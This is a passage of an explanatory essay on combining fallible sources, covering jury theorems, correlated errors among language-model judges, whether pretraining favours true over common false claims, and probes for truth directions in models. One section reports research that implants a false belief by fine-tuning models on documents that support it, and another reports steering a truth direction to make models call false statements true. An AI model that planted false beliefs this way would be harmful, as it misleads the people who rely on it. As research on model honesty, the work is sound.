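Independence is usually the least likely of Condorcet's assumptions to hold. Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still all believe the same convincing liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes. Its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. The interference experiments and the comparison with sound were common causes of the physicists' belief in the aether.

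Statisticians measure this dependence by the correlation r between the sources' errors. It is 0 if the sources are independent, and 1 if they are always right together or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of sources that are right, which measures how much that share fluctuates from question to question:

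$$\text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

For independent sources the part in brackets equals 1. So we can ask how many independent sources would give the same variance as our n dependent ones. The answer is the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For ten sources with r = 0.21, the effective number of independent sources is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more sources helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.21, even a million sources are worth fewer than five independent ones.

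Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that allows for common causes, and they describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups". The theorem assumes that sources are independent once we account for their shared evidence and circumstances, and that these help more often than they mislead. Suppose the shared evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, where each source is right 70% of the time, and misleads on the other 20%, where each source is right only 30% of the time. A single source is then right on 62% of all questions, and a majority of eleven on about 75%. As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% but never exceeds it, because a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong on the questions where the evidence misleads.

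### A thousand pages that repeat one report

Copying is the extreme case of a common cause. If a thousand web pages repeat one news report, r is 1 and the effective number is 1000 / (1 + 999), which is 1. A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a second independent source multiplies them by 1.5 again. But a page that copies the first source leaves the odds unchanged, because it would contain the same words whether the report was true or false.

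Most real cases fall between copying and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1989 model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose each of our thousand pages has a 50% chance of copying the report, and otherwise comes from a writer who investigated independently. The report and each independent writer have a 60% chance of being right. The correlation between two pages is the probability that both copied, 0.25, so the thousand pages have an effective number of about 4.

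The majority does even worse than one would expect from that number. If the report is wrong, only about 30% of the pages are right, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. If the report is right, about 80% of the pages are right. A vote among a thousand pages is therefore correct 60% of the time, as often as the report alone. With a very large number of pages, the vote is no more accurate than the report whenever the chance of copying is above one in six. At one in six, the correlation is less than 0.03, which would look negligible in a table of results.

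A rewritten report is harder for software to recognise than an exact duplicate, but shared mistakes are a useful clue to copying. Two pages with the same odd misprint probably share a source, which is less certain when they only agree on a correct date.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Condorcet assumed that all sources are equally accurate, but usually some are more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each source's accuracy without knowing the correct answers.

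Sources A, B and C answer many yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. Let p_A be the probability that A is right, and define A's *edge* as e_A = 2p_A − 1. The edge is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that flips a coin, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that

$$2 \times (\text{rate at which A and B agree}) - 1 = e_A \, e_B$$

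Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last leaves only A's edge:

$$e_A^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So A's edge is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, so the three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If it is −0.8, B's and C's edges are also negative, and the sources are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

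These two solutions give opposite true-or-false verdicts on every question, but they predict exactly the same pattern of agreement. The data therefore can't show which one is correct, however many questions the sources answer. To choose between them, we have to assume that the sources are better than chance or check a few answers in some other way.

If we assume the sources are better than chance, we can give more weight to the better ones. When A answers yes while B and C answer no, A's answer favours yes by odds of 9 to 1. The answers from B and C together favour no by 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, so they narrowly outweigh A's.

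Dawid and Skene's full method allows each source a different error rate for each kind of answer. It first guesses the answers, often by majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A simple majority vote can do better. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) labeled texts by a simple majority of eleven language models, citing earlier studies in which a majority of ten to twenty fairly good annotators outperformed Dawid and Skene's method.

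Copying can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose C copies every answer from B, which is still right 80% of the time. B and C then agree on every question, and A agrees with each of them on 74%. The same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C, and A's estimate falls from 90% to 74%, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

Anthropologists use similar mathematics in cultural consensus theory, which dates from the 1980s. They ask members of a community questions on one topic, such as which illnesses are contagious, and first check that a single pattern of answers dominates. They then estimate each person's "cultural competence" from the agreement between each pair of people, and weight the answers accordingly. The resulting "culturally correct" answers are what the community believes, which may or may not be true. If anthropologists had applied the method to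 physicists in 1890, the "culturally correct" answer would have been that light travels through an aether, and anyone who denied it would have received a lower competence score.

### Rescuing a correct minority

With all these methods, a correct minority usually loses unless its members have done well on other questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to identify a correct minority from a single question. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more popular than people predicted.

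In one study, most people said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, presumably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Suppose also that everyone knows these figures and initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

1. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to say yes gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, that Philadelphia is the capital. They predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, of people will say yes.
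2. Someone inclined to say no gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, that it is the capital. They predict that 66% will say yes.
3. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so in fact 60% say yes and 40% say no. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.
4. "Yes" is less popular than people predicted, and "no" is more popular, with 40% against a predicted 27%. The method chooses "no".

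If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have said yes, which is more than the predicted 77% or so, and the method would have chosen "yes". The method works because each prediction is a mixture of the two cases, so it lies between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote is at one end of that range.

The proof assumes a very large number of people who reason by Bayes' rule, know how the vote would divide in each case, and have independent private evidence. The method still works when some of these assumptions are relaxed, for instance if people only consider the case they think more likely. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always succeed, even with ideal reasoners. They construct two questions with the same votes and the same levels of confidence but opposite correct answers.

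In experiments covering 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge questions that people answered online. Another experiment asked art professionals whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to judge a work expensive.

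The method can't improve on the evidence people have, so in 1890 it might well have led to the conclusion that the aether exists. Most texts in a corpus also don't predict what other people think, but a writer who begins "contrary to popular belief" both disagrees with the majority and predicts its view. Cranks write this way as well, but the method favors their opinion only if it is more common than people expect.

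### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure how correlated language models' errors are by giving the models questions with known answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, as ten judges of which of two responses was better. Across 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

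Stronger models weren't more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On 400 pairs, these judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, hardly better than one of them alone. The strong models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. A panel of six strong and five small judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right on only 91.5% of pairs because the greater independence didn't make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

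Voting did much better in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which compared several methods of choosing among twelve candidate solutions that one model produced for each problem. One method took the most common answer among the twelve. Another had four models from different companies each solve the problem once, without seeing each other's work, and chose the candidate that matched their most common answer. The table gives results in percent for two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

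| | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of one model's answers | 36.7 | 95.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Vote across four models | 56.7 | 96.6 | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Best possible choice | 56.7 | 98.6 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| All four models give the same wrong answer | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Accuracy when all four agree | 100 | 99.5 | 76.9 | 70.2 |

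The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is unlikely to be chance, even though it amounts to only six of the 30 problems. The gain on GPQA could be chance. The vote also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to grade solutions, on all four sets of problems where Liu compared them.

Yet the four models' errors were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.47. Voting could still work because models that fail on the same problem needn't give the same wrong answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If two models out of five answer 204 and the others answer 96, 210 and 512, 204 wins with only 40% of the vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also points out that a correct answer can come first even when each attempt is more likely to be wrong.

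Liu's model of voting includes the probability s that a model which gets a problem wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts other models too. The probability that all four give that answer is then

$$s^4 \times P(\text{all four are wrong})$$

If s is one half, only one in sixteen of their joint failures is a unanimous error. When there are only two possible answers, as there were for the judges who chose between two responses, s is 1 and every joint failure is a unanimous error.

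Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases because they have only a few wrong options, and examiners often write some of them to be tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across a broad collection of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such percentages depend on the number of wrong options and how tempting each one is, so they aren't directly comparable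 between tests.

The Colombian result also looks worse than Liu's partly because its baseline is the best single model, which is harder to beat than Liu's baseline of repeated answers from one model. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the best model when the models differ greatly in ability. But voting doesn't require the answer key needed to identify the best model.

### Unanimous errors and correct minorities

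Agreement among one model's repeated answers is the weakest kind, because the model tends to repeat its errors. In Liu's experiments, the errors in one model's repeated answers had a correlation of 0.68. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked a small model each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert questions, where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong. Condorcet's 40% case would lead us to expect this, since asking again mostly repeats the mistake when the model is usually wrong.

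Wang and colleagues then looked for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer, gave them to the model, and asked the question again. The model abandoned 14–27% of its wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, but only 3–6% of its correct ones. Telling it to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 answers. Contrary evidence therefore helped distinguish wrong answers from correct ones where the votes could not, although the model kept most of its wrong answers.

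When models disagree, the minority is right fairly often. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions over two rounds. The models ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. The share was lowest, at 14%, on a test of what pronouns refer to and highest, at 47%, on a test of common sense. These results are compatible with the good results for voting, because they cover only the questions on which the models still disagreed. Always siding with the dissenter would have corrected 175 answers and, by He and colleagues' count, made 511 correct answers wrong.

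Asking another language model to settle the disagreements also did harm. GPT-4o read the debates and overturned the majority correctly 70 times but wrongly 94 times. A small statistical model did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. It used features of the debate such as who changed position and who offered new arguments, though GPT-4o supplied some of them by rating the reasoning. The method still needs questions with known answers, which He and colleagues used to choose the cut-offs for reversals separately for each test.

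Subject matter probably explains some of the remaining differences. Models can go wrong at many steps of a calculation and end up with different numbers. But they mostly have to recall legal rules and medical facts, which different companies' models have probably learned from many of the same texts. Liu examined the science questions that all four models got wrong in the same way and found shared habits, such as answering in the unit textbooks normally use when the question required another.

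## When texts contradict each other, does training favour the true version?

If a corpus contains both a common misconception and its correction, pretraining rewards a model for predicting each as often as it occurs. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued that larger models should therefore repeat more misconceptions, because they imitate their training texts more accurately. They tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the true but unhelpful answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

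The design may have contributed to this trend. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions partly because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, and they counted "no comment" as truthful, which helps a model that says little. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among fixed answers.

The trend has since reversed. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again. By 2025 the benchmark's creators judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version, presented in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They revised it because TurnTrout (2025) had pointed out in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that someone could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions, by following a few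 simple rules. *Judging by the cover* found a similar weakness in the new version, where six surface features, including negations, hedging and length, help to distinguish true answers from false ones.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that pretraining favours truth, because developers have also trained later models on feedback about accuracy. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so they may well be in the training corpora. A cleaner test needs a corpus in which researchers know exactly how often each version of a claim occurs.

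### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built such corpora and trained models from scratch on them alone. In the main experiments, each corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, and each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In some corpora, each wrong solution contains its own random slip, so a wrong answer to this problem might be 2x + 11. In others, the errors are coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to this type of problem follows the same false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer is 2x + 5.

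Krestnikov measures how much of the probability goes to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-making program could have written for that problem. A model that only copies the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%.

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates any preference for truth. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, with 50/55, or 91%, of the two answers' combined probability, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one.

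The table shows both measures, in percent, for models of four sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: share on correct solution | Scattered errors: pairwise comparisons won | Coherent error: share on correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
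| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model does prefer the correct solution to scattered errors, but only modestly. On a second corpus, the correct solution's share at that size was almost the same, 59.4%, and the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they prefer errors, because small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never occur in their texts. In a related test, the smallest model gave the correct answer a share of only 64% even after training on a corpus with no errors.

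When the error is coherent, no model favours the true solutions, whatever its size. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When the lengths match, the shares are between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. When half the texts consistently replaced "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo", the models didn't favour the originals.

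### Errors that follow a pattern

A model can predict a coherent error from the problem, but not scattered ones. To vary only this predictability, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and scored them all against the same list of possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the program picked its wrong answers from the list at random. In another, it added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. For example, it might always add 6 when the digit was 2. These errors look varied, but a model can learn the pattern.

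With random choices, the correct answer's share was 54.9% at 474 million parameters and 56.6% at 3.08 billion. With the learnable pattern, it fell to 43.4% and 43.7%, respectively. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share was near 49%.

A share below 50% could mean either that these models had come to favour the falsehood or that the pattern had only lowered their confidence in the correct answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern. Krestnikov's data can't show which explanation is right.

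Training did favour the truth over one coherent error, which added a fixed amount to the first product in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Another variant tied the coherent errors to checks from a different kind of task. There the correct solution won 60.5% of pairwise comparisons at 86 million parameters, but Krestnikov didn't measure its share. Perhaps a false rule does worse when it has to fit in with correct work, but neither result establishes that.

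Frequency matters a great deal when the error is coherent. The smallest model favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. (Pairwise comparison is fair here because each solution has only one false version.) Frequency matters less when the errors are scattered. With four scattered errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies.

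These results no longer support the idea behind the paper's title. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and one correct rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov therefore expected the preference for truth to grow as the false system became more complicated, and an earlier version of the paper reported that it did. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. The apparent gain came from splitting the false probability between two answers. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows this way, along with the claims that coherent errors push models below chance and that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

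The evidence for even the surviving result is limited. The share can be calculated only where somebody can list every possible wrong answer, which is feasible for algebra but not for most writing, and the largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial one. If the result does extend to larger models and ordinary writing, a model trained on the corpus from 1890 would probably favour the aether, because belief in it was a coherent error shared by a large majority.

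### How a model can outdo its sources

Splitting errors among different wrong answers misleads a pairwise test, but it helps a model answer correctly. In the example with ten wrong answers, a model that gives its most likely answer is always right, even though half its texts are wrong. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models answered this way and solved 52.8% of new problems after training on scattered errors, compared with 35.5% after training on coherent errors.

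In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain this as a majority vote among the sources, which can be more accurate than the individual sources for the same reason as in Condorcet's theorem. Under their assumptions, training teaches the model the average of the sources' probabilities. If the model draws its answers at random from that average, its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, so it can't beat the best source. But developers can shift probability towards the most likely answer by lowering a setting called the *temperature*. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the first to about 90%.

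Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three models on records of online games, limiting the players to those rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models saw lists of moves and results but never the rules. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players blunder at critical moments but in different ways. The 1500 model didn't surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that this left fewer errors to cancel.

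The method also works for facts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 writers describing an invented world, each of whom had 20% of the facts right. A model trained on their texts answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 writers gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

If 30 of those 80 had shared one misconception, however, it would have outnumbered the true answer 30 to 20. A low temperature would then make the model right less often. A model that copied the frequencies would still give the right answer a fifth of the time, while one that always gave its most likely answer would never do so.

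Abreu and colleagues point out that even a common misconception can be outnumbered in the texts if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 1,000 people have the same mistaken idea about a point of law, but only ten of them write about it, while 30 lawyers who know the right answer also write about it. Three-quarters of the texts are then right, even though most people are wrong. In the simulations, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each writer knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

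A model can also combine facts from different writers. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts when no single writer knew both. Their model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

### Learning which writers are reliable

Counting the texts on each side ignores who wrote them. Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to recognise groups of truthful writers, which they call personas. Public health agencies and encyclopaedias, for example, tend to write in a similar style and agree on many facts. A model that has learned to recognise this group could predict what its members would say about a new subject, even where most texts say something else.

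They tested the idea by training small models on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, one labelled true and the other false. For example, an operator might turn 3 and 2 into 5 in its true meaning (addition) and 1 in its false one (subtraction). Every equation began with its writer's name. Writers A and B mostly used the true meanings of all four operators, and C mostly used the false ones. Four more writers, D to G, appeared with only three of the operators. Of these writers, D mostly used the false meanings and G the true ones.

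Joshi and colleagues tested what the model would predict when D or G used the fourth operator. It predicted the true meaning for G and the false one for D, so it had extended each writer's habits to a new case. They then changed the training texts so that A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators. Without a group of consistently truthful writers, the clear pattern disappeared, and the model tended to predict the false meaning for G.

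But Joshi and colleagues had randomly chosen which meaning of each operator to label true. The model learned that certain writers go together, and it would have learned the same thing from the same equations with the labels swapped, because nothing in the texts made one group right. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so their account explains how a model could follow expert opinion against a popular myth, but not how it could correct the experts.

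Joshi and colleagues also found signs of personas in Alpaca, an existing language model. Further training on correct answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 32% to 58%, as judged by people. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. The questions are about unrelated facts, so Alpaca can hardly have learned the answers to some from the answers to others. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a style instead, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate collection of misconceptions, it improved only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

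### Giving more weight to consistent sources

A model might also learn more from a source whose earlier statements proved useful. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In a two-stage experiment, they used random strings as code names for famous people and marked each statement about a code name with one of two tags, each representing a source.

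1. In the first stage, the model trained on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. The answers always fitted the statements with one tag (xyz was a queen) and always contradicted those with the other.
2. In the second stage, it trained on statements about new code names, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model's answers about the new names agreed more with statements marked with the reliable tag than with those marked with the unreliable tag. The second stage didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage had changed how it learned from new text.

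The effect was small, but it became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they found that training on a statement with the reliable tag changes the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the matching questions. The directions are less similar for the unreliable tag. When they asked the model directly whom a new code name stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains puzzling.

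"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training data. In a version of the experiment where the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on that tag's occasional false statements than on the other tag's occasional correct ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could come to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way if enough texts consistently support them.

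More recent tests give little sign that models weigh sources well. Some of these tests put the sources in the prompt, so they measure how models read rather than how they learn. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models received a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source that contradicted each other, and none consistently followed the trustworthy one. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often followed whichever came last. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, each with a predicted answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have moved them away from it. In *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to rate how trustworthy its documents were before it revised its answers raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

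Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to testing how sources affect learning, because they trained existing models on additional documents that supported a false claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and this made no difference to how far the models accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance somewhat on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

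## What do the truth directions inside language models encode?

Each time a language model reads a sentence, it has to use its parameters to recompute whatever it has learned about which claims are correct. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for the result of this computation in the model's internal states. In many models they have found a *truth direction*, a direction in those states along which true and false statements separate. But training texts that mostly agree could produce such a direction whether or not they were right, so finding one doesn't show what it encodes.

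### How a probe finds a direction

A language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two. The first measures how strongly the place names in a sentence are associated, and the second whether the sentence is true. The table gives invented states for four sentences.

| Sentence | Label | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 2 | 1 |
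| Paris is in Japan. | false | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | true | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | 2 | −1 |

A simple kind of probe subtracts the average state of the false statements from the average state of the true ones. If we train it on the first two sentences only, the difference is (4, 2). The probe then gives any state (a, b) the score 4a + 2b, and labels the sentence true if the score is above zero. The two training sentences score 10 and −10, so the probe labels both correctly. But "Paris is not in Japan" scores −6 and "Paris is not in France" scores 6, so it gets both negations wrong. The probe has mostly learned to detect whether a sentence pairs Paris with France.

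If we train on all four sentences, the two averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). The probe now uses only the second number and labels every sentence correctly. But we could relabel the second number "most texts support this sentence" without changing the table or the probe.

Researchers test a probe on labelled statements that they kept out of its training, preferably about another subject or in another form. They also have to check that training the probe didn't create the pattern. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained probes on the resulting states. These probes ranked a true statement above a false one only 50–58% of the time, depending on the type of probe. Probes trained on the original model's states did so every time, so the pattern comes from pretraining.

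### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of Llama 2. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means, along with negations of many of these statements. They read the model's state at the full stop, where the model appears to collect information about the whole sentence.

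In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The negations behaved much as in the two-number example. A model computes its states in a series of steps called layers. In the early layers of the middle-sized model, true statements about cities separated from false ones in one direction, while their negations separated in the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions lined up.

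A truth direction might only record how probable a sentence is. For plain statements about Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability the largest model gave the statement, and for the negated statements at −0.89. Negation reverses the relationship because "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well where truth and probability went together, but worse than chance on some of the sets where they did not. So the truth probes captured more than probability.

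They then added the truth direction to the model's states for false statements about Spanish words and asked the model whether each statement was true. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81 in the largest model. Subtracting it from the states of true statements, to make them look false, scored 0.95.

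The direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had an effect, scoring 0.68 and 0.27, even though it was a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because probability and truth are so closely correlated for the Spanish words, but leave the question open. They also acknowledge that they can't use uncontroversial statements to distinguish what is true from what is "commonly believed".

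### How predicting text could create a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model could learn to mark statements as true even though the pretraining objective doesn't reward it for doing so. If false statements tend to occur near other false statements, a model that detects one can better predict what comes next.

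Researchers built a small artificial dataset in which each text has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are drawn at random from a list of A attributes. We can compare two models that have memorised all the facts and have to predict the last token.

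1. The first model ignores the opening pair, so it can't tell which kind of text it is reading. Its best strategy is to give the stored attribute, "Tokyo", a probability of about ρ, and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list.
2. The second model keeps track of one hidden bit, whether the opening pair was correct. If it was, the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 1. If it wasn't, every attribute gets 1/A.
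3. When A is large, the average penalties of the two models are about

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\rho)\log A$$

4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This saving is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how much information the hidden bit carries. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when half the texts are true, 0.72 when 80% are, and 0.08 when 99% are. Training lowers the penalty, so it favours a model that tracks the bit, but only weakly when falsehoods are rare.

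A model with a single layer can find the bit by comparing the attribute it has stored with the one it reads. In a simplified version of their model, reading "France" adds a Paris component to the state and subtracts a France component. Reading "Paris" next does the reverse, so the components cancel. Reading "Tokyo" instead subtracts a Tokyo component and adds a Japan component, so nothing cancels. The state then contains four components, and if each has size 1, their combined length is √4, or 2.

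The model next rescales its whole state to a fixed length, a standard step in language models. If the opening pair has cancelled out, the rescaling enlarges the part of the state that predicts the last token, and the model gives its stored answer a higher probability. If the pair hasn't cancelled out, the leftover components take up most of the length and the prediction is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the rescaling also lets a straight line separate true texts from false ones.

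In their experiments with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, the models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 steps. When the researchers trained every part of the model on true texts alone, no truth direction appeared.

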